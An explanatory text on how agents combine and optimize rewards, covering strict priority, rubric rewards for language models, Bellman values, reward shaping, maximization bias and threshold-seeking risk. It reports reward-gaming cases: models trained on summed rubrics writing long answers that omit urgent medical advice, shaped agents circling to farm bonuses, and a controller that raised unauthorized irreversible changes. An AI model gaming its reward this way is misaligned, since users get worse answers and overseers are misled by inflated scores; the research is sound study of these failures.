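Strict priority ranks the attributes. The agent compares options on the first attribute, moves to the second only if they tie on the first, and so on down the list. The technical name is lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. Strict priority suits people who think some values should never be traded for others, because no amount of a lower attribute can make up for a loss on a higher one.

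No single score can reproduce this order when the attributes vary continuously. Razzaq and colleagues prove this for robot planning, and an example with two attributes, risk first and time second, shows why. At each level of risk, the score has to leave a gap between the slowest plan and the fastest. These gaps can't overlap, because every plan at a lower risk must outscore every plan at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would need a fraction of its own, but a continuous range of risks has more levels than there are fractions.

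The problem goes away with whole-number scores. If the second attribute runs from 0 to 99, the formula 100 × first + second gives exactly the right order. But this stops working once the agent multiplies scores by probabilities. A 1% chance of one extra point on the first attribute adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the expected total, so two extra points on the second outweigh it.

For an agent that keeps strict priority under uncertainty, a one-in-a-billion chance of a top-ranked harm outweighs any lower-ranked benefit, even the rescue of a thousand people. If avoiding the loss of the drone comes first, the drone never takes off, because any flight is riskier than staying on the ground. If finding the person comes first, the drone will accept a near-certain crash to raise the chance of a find from 60% to 60.001%. Two options rarely tie exactly on the first attribute, so the agent almost never considers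 the second and in effect has only one aim.

Razzaq and colleagues relax the order by treating costs as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance the user sets. This again requires a threshold, and it can produce a cycle if an agent compares plans one pair at a time. Suppose plans A, B and C have risks of 1.0%, 1.8% and 2.6% and take 30, 20 and 10 minutes. With a tolerance of one percentage point, B beats A on time and C beats B on time, but A beats C on risk. An agent can avoid this by keeping every plan within the tolerance of the lowest risk, here A and B, and picking the faster one, B.

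Many games rank groups of actions instead of attributes. A guard might have one group for combat and another for daily life, with scores inside each. When an enemy appears, the guard considers only the combat group, so it fights with a score of 0.4 even though eating scores 0.95. The designer can fix each group's rank or let it depend on the situation, so that eating moves up when the guard is close to starving. The top group applies only in certain situations, so the guard can choose from lower groups the rest of the time. PX4 similarly ranks failsafes by severity, but uses fixed responses instead of scores.

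### What summing did to medical answers

A large experiment with language models compared several of these ways of combining points, using the same criteria. Developers often train a model with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that each carry points. A second model, called the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. The usual reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Criteria for unwanted behaviour have negative points, and a result below 0 counts as 0.

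*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, stating that the pain followed the accident earns 8, and describing whiplash earns 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs loses 10 points but can earn 15 from the other two criteria. If it meets every other criterion, it scores 223/233, or 96%.

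The researchers first tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the checklist without any analysis added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of deleting the advice and recommending the needless test were no larger than the judge's ordinary variation.

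They then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), in medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and they repeated every run with three random seeds. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists from HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers did not use in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

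Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of medical advice. A group earns its points only if all of its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The car-accident rubric becomes four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. An answer that gets the emergency group wrong now loses 59 of the 233 points, or 25%.

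Grouping criteria changes how much each one affects the reward during training. Suppose a group of four criteria earns its points only when an answer meets all four, and the answer meets each one independently. If it meets each of the other three half the time, a gain in the chance of meeting the fourth earns only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of what it would earn if the fourth criterion alone carried the group's full weight. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, the figure is 73%. Training therefore gives little reward for improving on one criterion until the answer usually meets the others.

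The smaller model's medical results were as follows:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, with the criteria's wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
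| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277 characters.

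In the controls, answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone wasn't the cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, which suggests that a designer can't fix the problem just by tuning the weights. A strong penalty for departing from the original model brought appropriateness back up to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4 because the model had learned so little. Sorting the criteria into groups without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

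But the experiment doesn't show that strict vetoes are the best remedy. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, and so did a single overall mark from the judge. The only thing these versions share is that no criterion earns points by itself. When the whole checklist was one all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing others.

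A missing criterion explains part of the damage. When the researchers added one item for relevant, focused answers suited to the user, appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, which is most of the gain ProRubric made without the item. ProRubric with the item reached 43.1. The improvement is unsurprising because the item nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria, but it shows that the choice of which results to score matters as well as the formula for combining them.

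ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. For each example, the researchers used the answer that scored best out of six on a rubric. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a separate medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.

All of these grades came from models. On answers that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale to 1, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worse on complex responses. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, although groups from another model gave a similar result in one run. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different company, also ranked ProRubric above the sum and below the untrained model. In blind comparisons without a rubric, both judges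 preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, but they disagreed about ProRubric. Where a judge had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the ProRubric one 33% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 80% of the time.

The researchers graded all four subjects on the same four criteria for appropriateness. Outside medicine, training on sums lowered the score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric beat the sum in every subject. In science, grouping the original criteria, or rewriting them one by one without grouping them, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites, recovered 7.5. On questions that asked for a broad survey of research, the sum did slightly better than ProRubric, at 62.9 against 61.1 for the smaller model. Adding points is reasonable for such questions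 because each extra relevant item is worth something by itself.

### The dispute over a single number

The choice of formula is part of a wider argument about whether one number can express everything an intelligent agent should aim for. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize a scalar reward, which is a single number at each step. They argued that this number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that keep several goals separate as solutions to special cases.

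Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number is the special case. A list of rewards can have one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but the reverse isn't true. They pointed out that weighted sums miss some options and that strict priority can't be turned into a score. They also argued from biology that, although evolution may select for reproduction alone, animals have separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain, each of which becomes urgent on its own timescale. They accepted that an agent could acquire knowledge or learn to imitate with a single reward.

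The mathematical objections are narrower than they first appear. No weighted sum will lead an agent to choose the shared delivery, but the delivery's product of 16 is also a single number, and an agent that maximizes the product will choose it. The designer can't award the product step by step, though. If the drone serves the first group for (4, 0) and then the second for (0, 4), the product is 0 at each step, although the totals multiply to 16. The designer can award the 16 once, at the end of the mission, if the agent keeps track of what each group has received, but the agent will learn more slowly, as with any reward that comes only at the end. No single score can represent strict priority over continuous attributes, but few designers would want an agent that follows such a priority to the letter.

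Changing goals are a stronger reason to keep the scores separate. If a rescue service decides that time matters twice as much as before, an agent that has kept them separate can apply the new weights to what it already knows, but one that has seen only totals has to learn again because it can't tell how much of each total came from time.

Bao and colleagues want language models to keep values separate and to treat some safety, legal and privacy requirements as hard priorities. In their pilot test, four models handled conflicts of values, disagreements and missing information well in only 13.7% of 364 responses. The test didn't compare ways of combining scores, so it can't show that hard priorities would do better.

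Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the weighted sum but attribute part of its poor record to combining the goals too early. During training, an agent estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. If an action was 5 points better for speed and 5 points worse for energy, an equally weighted sum is zero and the agent learns nothing from it. In their tests, combining early shrank these estimates by 60–65%. Their method makes a separate estimate for each goal, limits how far each one can change the agent's behaviour, and only then applies the weights. On standard simulated control tasks, it found a wider and better range of trade-offs than earlier methods. The limits mean the update is no longer a plain weighted sum, but the result suggests that some failures attributed to using a single score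 come from how agents learn from it.

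## Choosing the next action from predicted totals

A combined score measures how good a result is, but many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later. Suppose a drone with a low battery can photograph a nearby building for 3 points, but doing so would leave it without power for anything else. It can also recharge, losing 5 points for the delay, and then carry out a survey worth 40. An agent that always picks the action with the most immediate points would take the photograph and finish with 3 points, while recharging first would earn it −5 + 40 = 35.

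To avoid this, an agent needs to look ahead and score each action together with all the moves likely to follow it. A forecast of two moves is enough to find the survey. But if recharging took three moves, an agent that forecast only three would count the points lost by recharging and miss the survey, so it would take the photograph.

*Agents' Last Doubt* reports an extreme case of this problem in a controller trained to choose actions for a language model. Each possible action was scored by trying it in a simulated retail or airline task and letting the model continue for a fixed number of turns. The simulator's grader gives zero to any conversation that stops before its natural end. Handing the task over was the only action that ended a conversation by itself, so no other action could score above zero. The controller handed the task over at all 6,771 decisions. The paper attributes this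 result to the shortened forecasts and draws no conclusion about how well the controller could choose.

### Discounting and the Bellman equation

With a discount factor of γ, recharging is worth −5 + 40γ, since the survey comes one step later. This is more than the photograph's 3 points whenever γ is above 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the drone still recharges as long as the survey comes no more than 15 steps later.

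In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) compares three discount factors in a corridor of five squares. The agent earns 1 point for entering the square at one end, and the episode stops at either end. At γ = 0, an agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer either direction, because neither earns anything on the next step. At γ = 1, it still has no reason to prefer one, because it can step the wrong way, turn round and earn the full point. At γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 and stepping the wrong way first is worth 0.73, so the agent takes the short route.

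A penalty for each step, such as the search drone's −1 per minute, also makes an agent hurry, but it doesn't shrink distant losses as discounting does. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 200 points 20 steps away counts for only 24. A designer who wants speed while still counting late accidents in full can leave γ at 1 and penalize each step, provided the mission is sure to end.

Long missions have far too many possible courses for an agent to list. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, breaks the problem into single steps. In words, the value of a situation is the points from the best action now, plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, averaged over the possible results. In symbols:

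V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, R(s, a) is the expected immediate points from taking a in s, s′ is the next situation, and E is the average. V(s) is the highest expected total the agent can reach from s onward.

The equation has V on both sides, so the agent can't just read off the answer. Value iteration solves it by starting with a guess, usually zero, and applying the right-hand side again and again. With γ = 0.9, the drone's two situations go like this:

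| Round | Value of a low battery | Value of a full battery |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | larger of 3 and −5 + 0 = 3 | 40 |
| 2 | larger of 3 and −5 + 0.9 × 40 = 31 | 40 |

After the first round, the photograph still looks best. The second round carries the survey's value back one step, and recharging then looks best. In general, Murphy shows that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth when γ = 0.9. Once the values are right, the agent can choose well by comparing single steps, because the value of the next situation already includes everything that comes after it.

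Real missions can rarely be solved exactly. If a drone has to keep track of whether it has searched each of 100 cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or more than 10³⁰. The agent can instead work out values only for situations it can reach from its starting point, or learn estimates from experience. Suppose it values a low battery at 10, then recharges and arrives in a situation that it values at 40. From this step, it calculates a new value of −5 + 0.9 × 40 = 31 for the low battery. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, to 12.1. This method, temporal difference learning, lets the agent learn after every step. The agent could also wait until the mission ends and use the actual total, which doesn't depend on other estimates but varies a lot because it adds up many chance events.

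### Bonuses for progress

Reward shaping adds bonuses for progress to speed up learning. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away and worth 100 points, the agent loses a point for each step, and the mission lasts at most 100 steps. The designer adds 5 points for every step nearer and nothing for a step back. The agent can then gain a net 3 points each time it steps forward and then back.

| Course | No bonuses | +5 nearer, 0 back | +5 nearer, −5 back |
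|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 90 | 140 | 140 |
| Pace for 90 steps, then go to the goal | 0 | 275 | 50 |
| Pace for all 100 steps | −100 | 150 | −100 |

With the one-sided bonus, pacing for the whole mission earns more points than going straight to the goal, and an agent that plans well will pace until the last possible moment before finishing the job.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Murphy gives the example of a football player that earns points for touching the ball and so touches it over and over instead of trying to win.

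Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential and written Φ. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table's last column, γ is 1 and the potential is −5 for each step remaining, so a step nearer earns 5 and a step back loses 5. The bonuses around any loop add up to zero. In a loop from A to B to C and back to A, for example, they are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C), and each potential is added once and subtracted once.

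When γ is below 1, the bonuses around a loop don't cancel exactly, but the agent still gains nothing from the loop. At γ = 0.9 and 10 steps from the goal, a step nearer earns 0.9 × (−45) + 50 = 9.5 and the step back earns 0.9 × (−50) + 45 = 0. This resembles the one-sided bonus, but the loop also delays the direct trip by two steps, which reduces the value of that trip's bonuses from 50 to 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. Adding the 9.5 from the loop brings the total back to 50.

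In the proof, subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the same problem with bonuses. The bonuses therefore lower the score of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that this applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the problem with bonuses is also nearly optimal without them.

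Under the last scheme in the table, the first two courses gain 50 points in bonuses and the third gains none, because it ends 10 steps from the goal. This difference can change the agent's decision. If the goal were worth only 5 points, going there would score 5 − 10 = −5 without bonuses, so the agent should stay where it is and score 0. With the bonuses, going scores +45, so the agent would go. The designer can prevent this by giving every ending the same potential, usually zero. An agent that stays put then also collects the 50 points when the mission ends.

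Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Multiplying all the points by the same positive number keeps the best policy the same, and so does adding a constant at each step in the settings they consider. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes, such as increasing the penalty on an action that was already the worst choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that keep the best policies the same.

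The formula works with any potential, but the ideal one is the true value of each situation. For the low-battery drone, that means a potential of 31 with a low battery, 40 with a full one and 0 at the end. Recharging then scores −5 + 0.9 × 40 − 31 = 0 and taking the photograph scores 3 − 31 = −28, so even an agent with no lookahead recharges. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate of them can still help.

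Klassen describes such estimates from the 1999 experiments. In a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or −12.5 for a goal 10 squares away. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag. Counting flags works better there than measuring distance to the goal, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction from the goal.

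Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent can start with the potentials as its estimates instead of receiving these bonuses. It makes the same updates throughout learning either way, and for many common ways of choosing actions, it also behaves identically. A designer can therefore often set the starting estimates without changing the point table.

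### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Predicted totals contain errors, so an agent that picks the highest prediction tends to choose options it has overestimated. Suppose an agent has five options that are all truly worth 0. Its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −10 and 10. The highest of the five estimates is about 11.6 on average. All five estimates fall below zero only one time in 32, so the agent almost always expects a gain from an option worth 0.

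The overestimate grows with the number of options. It averages 5.6 with two options, 15.4 with ten and 25 with a hundred. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and reinforcement learning researchers call it maximization bias.

When all the options are equally good, the error does no harm, though the agent will tend to score less than it predicted. The error does harm when the agent has a safe alternative. If the sixth option were a certain gain of 5 points, at least one of the other five would look better 84% of the time, and the agent would give up the 5 points for nothing. For the same reason, an agent with many uncertain plans and one reliable option, such as going home, will tend to go home too rarely.

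Learning can make the overestimation worse, because the Bellman equation also uses the highest estimate at each step to update the estimate for the step before. If each step of a long mission offered the same five worthless options, with new errors each time and γ = 0.9, the overestimates would build up to about 11.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 116 points.

One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to pull uncertain estimates further. Suppose the true values of such options have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 12 with a typical error of 2 shrinks to 11.5, while an estimate of 18 with a typical error of 15 shrinks to 5.5. The agent should therefore choose the first option, even though its original estimate was lower. The error sizes are also guesses, but assuming that every error is zero would be less accurate.

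Double Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, uses two sets of estimates from separate data. It picks the action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the example with five worthless options, the second set's estimate for the chosen option would average zero. The data must be separate, since asking the same language model twice would not help much if it made the same mistake both times.

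### Switching between nearly equal options

An agent that rescores its options at every step may also switch between them too often. Suppose a drone is 20 minutes from each of two casualties who are equally worth reaching, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each time the forecasts are updated while the drone hovers, each casualty has an even chance of having the higher one.

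If the score includes travel time, the drone soon stops switching between casualties. After it flies towards the first for a minute, that trip is a minute shorter and the other a minute longer, which gives the first a lead of 2 points. The chance that the drone turns back after the next forecast is 24%. After three minutes the lead is 6 points and the chance is under 2%. An agent keeps switching for longer when the forecast errors are larger, or when its steps bring no measurable progress, as when a language model alternates between two searches that both find nothing.

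The usual remedy is to have the agent keep to its present course unless another option scores higher by at least some margin, say 5 points. For two equal options with the errors above, this cuts the chance of a switch at each new forecast from 50% to about 4%. But the agent will also stay with an option that is up to 5 points worse, so the margin should be no larger than the errors require. A designer can instead have the agent keep to each choice for a minimum time, except in emergencies, or average several forecasts before each decision. Whichever method is used, the forecast should include any fuel or time wasted by turning back.

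### SURE-Act: learning from the actions not taken

Past records rarely show how good an agent's forecasts were, because they contain only the results of the actions it took. *Agents' Last Doubt* (October 2026) dealt with this by testing the alternatives. The tests ran in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a user's requests. At each decision, the model could ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one.

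The researchers saved the environment at 1,036 decision points from 82 families of similar tasks. At each point they made a copy for every permitted action, forced the model to take that action for one turn, and let it finish the task in its own way. This gave 3,115 outcomes. They scored each one with the formula

score = success − λ × cost − η × critical error

A critical error is an irreversible change that the environment accepts without the required authorization. The weights λ and η were both 1, and halving or doubling either one made little difference to how well the controller chose actions.

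They then trained a small language model, the controller SURE-Act, to predict success, cost and critical errors for each action. Only the differences between actions affect the choice, so they also penalized the controller for ranking two actions in the wrong order or predicting too small a gap between them. This raised the average score of its choices by 0.031.

When each action gets only one trial, training on order can favour an action that is worse on average. Suppose one action beats another by 0.9 in 11% of runs and loses by 0.1 in the other 89%. It is better by 0.01 on average, but this method will favour the other action because it wins more often. The single trials were also unreliable. When the researchers repeated the process at 725 decision points, changing only the random seed, the best action changed at 345 of them, although the action that did best overall was the same each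 time.

The trials tested one forced action followed by the model's own choices. They didn't cover a controller that keeps intervening, so SURE-Act has a stopping rule. If it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it gives up control before carrying out the third and lets the model finish the task. Without the rule, it intervened at 93% of decisions and lowered the model's ToolSandbox score by 0.071. With the rule, it intervened at 23% and raised the score by 0.034.

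The researchers later varied the number of repeats, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as the main model. The unseen tasks came from 89 families that were not used in development.

| Repeats before giving up control | Gain, development tasks | Gain, unseen tasks | Share of decisions changed, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.038 | +0.036 | 10% |
| 3 | +0.036 | +0.023 | 20% |
| 4 | +0.035 | +0.004 | 32% |
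| 5 | +0.012 | −0.007 | 42% |

The controller did better when it intervened less, so its scores may not have contributed much. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, but always with the same kind of action, gained 0.008. SURE-Act outperformed the schedule by 0.020, and by 0.014 in a repeat, but both differences could be due to chance.

In the main tests on unseen tasks, the gains were 0.058 with a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.022 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.025 with a 14-billion-parameter model. For the two smaller models, the confidence intervals included zero after the analysis accounted for similarities among tasks in the same family. SURE-Act had much larger leads over two rules adapted from earlier work, 0.151 and 0.144, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both adapted rules intervened at every decision, mostly to ask questions, which made conversations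 longer and costlier.

The recorded trials test the controller's choices more directly, and in them it captured 8.3% of what a perfect selector would have gained over the best single action. On the unseen families, it captured none of that gain and ranked the actions no better than chance. Much of the lost gain came from decisions where asking the user was best, because SURE-Act almost never asked. In another test, the researchers placed a missing fact either in the environment, where the model could look it up, or with the user, whom it had to ask. The controller preferred looking it up in both cases and got none of the 24 pairs right.

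SURE-Act also made critical errors slightly more common, even though its formula penalized them. Their rate rose by 0.022 on the development tasks, and by 0.004 and 0.012 on the unseen tasks with the two smaller models. The average score still improved because the model completed more tasks.

Part of the reason might have been that SURE-Act's formula subtracts a penalty for these errors, while ToolSandbox sets the whole score to zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the two scores match when a task succeeds despite a critical error, since 1 − 1 = 0 before costs. If the task also fails, the formula gives −1 and ToolSandbox gives 0, so under ToolSandbox's rule an agent that is sure to fail loses no further points by making a critical error.

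The researchers measured the effect of this mismatch by choosing actions with perfect knowledge of SURE-Act's formula and scoring them by ToolSandbox's rule. These choices achieved 91.5% of the possible gain, so the mismatch lost at most 8.5%, far less than the poor forecasts did. However, critical errors occurred in only about 4% of the trials. The choice between a penalty and a zero could matter more where such errors are common or where the penalty has a different weight.

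### Asking the model for its own estimates

The controller that Liu and colleagues built in March 2026 avoids the expense of testing alternatives. At each step it asks the language model to estimate the quantities in its formula:

U = gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

The controller keeps each estimate between 0 and 1. Suppose all three weights are 0.5. A search with a gain of 0.7, a step cost of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.4 and no redundancy scores 0.4. If the model has already made a similar search and redundancy is 0.6, the score falls to 0.1. If answering scores 0.3, the controller would choose the search in the first case and the answer in the second.

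Unlike the Bellman equation, this formula has no separate term for the value of the next situation. A search earns nothing until the model uses what it found, so the estimated gain has to include the benefit to later steps. The estimates are weak, but they do influence what the agent does, since it rarely continues when the predicted gain is low.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the controller one at a time to find out what each contributed:

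| Version | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.238 | 1,273 |
| Without uncertainty | 0.249 | 1,670 |
| Without redundancy | 0.244 | 1,793 |
| Without estimated gain | 0.262 | 2,717 |
| Without the controls on stopping | 0.262 | 2,717 |

Every removal slightly improved the answers but increased token use. With only 200 questions, differences of one or two hundredths in F1 may be due to chance, but the differences in tokens are large. The formula mainly made the agent stop sooner. That is useful to a company that pays by the token, although ReAct was still cheaper and more accurate.

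Changing how the penalty was defined had a modest effect. When the team replaced the penalty per step with one based on tokens, F1 rose from 0.236 to 0.256, but the agent used 1,309 tokens per question instead of 1,294. The stricter check for repetition, which compared the meaning of searches as well as their wording, saved tokens without lowering F1. But these comparisons made the controller take 18% longer, and its formula penalized repeated searches without counting the work of detecting them.

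## What aiming for a net positive total does to behaviour

An instruction to finish a mission net positive can mean at least three things. The agent could seek the highest expected total, as the agents described so far do. It could accept any action whose expected points are above zero. Or it could choose whatever gives it the best chance of finishing above zero, however narrowly.

Suppose one decision remains. A safe move earns 20 points for certain. A risky move earns 60 points with a probability of 0.3 and loses 10 with a probability of 0.7, so it is worth 18 − 7 = +11 on average. An agent that seeks the highest expected total always plays safe, because 20 is more than 11 whatever its running total. An agent that accepts any action with positive expected points may make either move, perhaps whichever it considers first. For an agent that cares only about finishing above zero, the choice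 depends on the running total:

| Total before the move | Total after the safe move | Total after the risky move | Chance of finishing above zero (safe, risky) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70 | −50 | −10 or −80 | 0%, 0% | Either |
| −30 | −10 | +30 or −40 | 0%, 30% | Risky |
| +5 | +25 | +65 or −5 | 100%, 30% | Safe |
| +15 | +35 | +75 or +5 | 100%, 100% | Either |

When an agent can take or leave each action without affecting the others, accepting every action with a positive expected value is sensible and also produces the highest expected total. When actions compete, this rule can miss the highest total. If a drone can spend its last hour of battery on a survey worth 5 points or on one worth 50, both are acceptable, and the drone may do the smaller one just because that request came first. Subtracting the value of the best alternative would correct this, since the smaller survey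 would then be worth 5 − 50 = −45. But the agent would then have to compare all its options, as it would if it were seeking the highest total.

### Taking risks when behind

At −30, the agent that aims only to finish above zero will gamble, although this lowers its average final total from −10 to −19. It also gambles at any other total above −60 and up to −20. Above −20 and up to +10, it plays safe. At −60 or below, neither move can bring it above zero, and above +10, both moves leave it above zero.

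The number of moves left also matters. With two moves left, an agent at −30 can play safe twice and finish at +10, so it doesn't need to gamble. McMillen (2006) makes this point about a team of robots trying to reach a threshold score. The team's best strategy depends on the time remaining and the points so far, as well as on the present situation. *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds* (Kane and Simmons, 2012) gives the example of a losing ice hockey team that replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes a heavier defeat more likely but improves the chance of a tying goal. A team that wanted the best average goal difference over a season might never do it.

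An agent can greatly improve its chance of reaching a target score by taking its running total into account. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, by Xu and Mannor, gives an example in which the first step adds or removes one point with equal probability. The agent then either passes, for no points, or takes a bet that adds one point or removes two, again with equal probability. Its target is a total of at least zero. Always passing and always betting each succeed half the time, while passing after a gain and betting after a loss succeeds 75% of the time. Compared with always passing, this strategy lowers the average total by a quarter of a point and the worst possible total from −1 to −3.

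Finding the best plan for such a target is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Xu and Mannor prove this by adapting the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pick valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. They turn it into a mission where each item adds points but also a risk of ruin, with heavier items carrying more risk. However, if the points are whole numbers, standard planning methods work once the agent treats its running total as part of its situation. It then earns a single point at the end for meeting the target and nothing otherwise. Tracking the total makes the problem larger. Over 20 steps, with at most 10 points gained or lost at each, the total can take 401 values, so each original situation may become 401.

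Kane and Simmons avoid this expansion by preparing several plans, some riskier than others, and running each many times to see how its totals vary. At every step, the agent follows the plan with the best chance of beating the target from its present total, or the one with the highest expected total if plans tie. They tested the method on pizza deliveries and on a version of Super Mario Bros that awards 100 points for finishing and 1 for each coin or monster, and deducts 10 for dying. The riskier plans more often had Mario go after every coin or monster in sight, which could raise the score but kept him in danger for longer. They report that switching between plans increased the agent's chance of winning.

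A target of this kind suits missions with a real cut-off. Xu and Mannor mention a driver on the way to the airport, who cares more about catching the plane than about the average journey time. The search drone's mission has no such cut-off at zero, because for the rescue service a score of +1 is hardly better than −1, while −215 is much worse than either.

Xu and Mannor also consider a compromise in which the agent maximises its expected total while keeping a minimum chance of reaching the target. Suppose the agent at −30 needs at least a 15% chance of finishing above zero. It can choose between the two moves by flipping a coin, which gives it exactly a 15% chance and an average gain of 15.5 points, compared with 11 if it always gambles.

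### Animals short of food

Biologists have a similar theory about foraging. A small bird has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it has time to visit only one of two feeders. The first always gives three seeds, and the second gives none or six with equal probability. A bird that needs two more seeds should choose the first feeder, and a bird that needs five should choose the second. Under this theory, called the energy budget rule, an animal should avoid risk if it expects to meet its needs and seek risk if it expects to fall short.

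The rule came from experiments with yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how Caraco and colleagues offered the birds a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, while those short of energy chose the variable one.

Later evidence has been less favourable. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the support from an extensive literature as weak. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time at risky feeding sites than at standard ones with the same average when the journey between sites was short, but equal time at both when the journey was long and food therefore came more slowly. The rule predicts a shift in that direction, but the rats never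 came to prefer risk. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent to risk and mice deprived of food or water avoided it, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Lim and colleagues revised the rule so that animals should also be indifferent to risk when their energy budget is very low or very high. The scoring agent is indifferent at −70 and at +15 for the same reason. The mice could fit this version if deprivation moved them from a very high budget to a moderately high one, much as the agent starts to play safe when its total drops from +15 to +5. But a rule that allows for so many patterns is hard to test unless researchers know how much food the animal needs to survive, whereas the designer of a scoring agent knows that its threshold is zero.

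### Choosing where zero lies

Starting every mission with 20 extra points doesn't affect an agent that seeks the highest expected total, because all its options improve by 20, but it does affect an agent that wants only to finish above zero. With the extra points, the agent at −30 would be at −10. The safe move would then take it to +10, so it would stop gambling.

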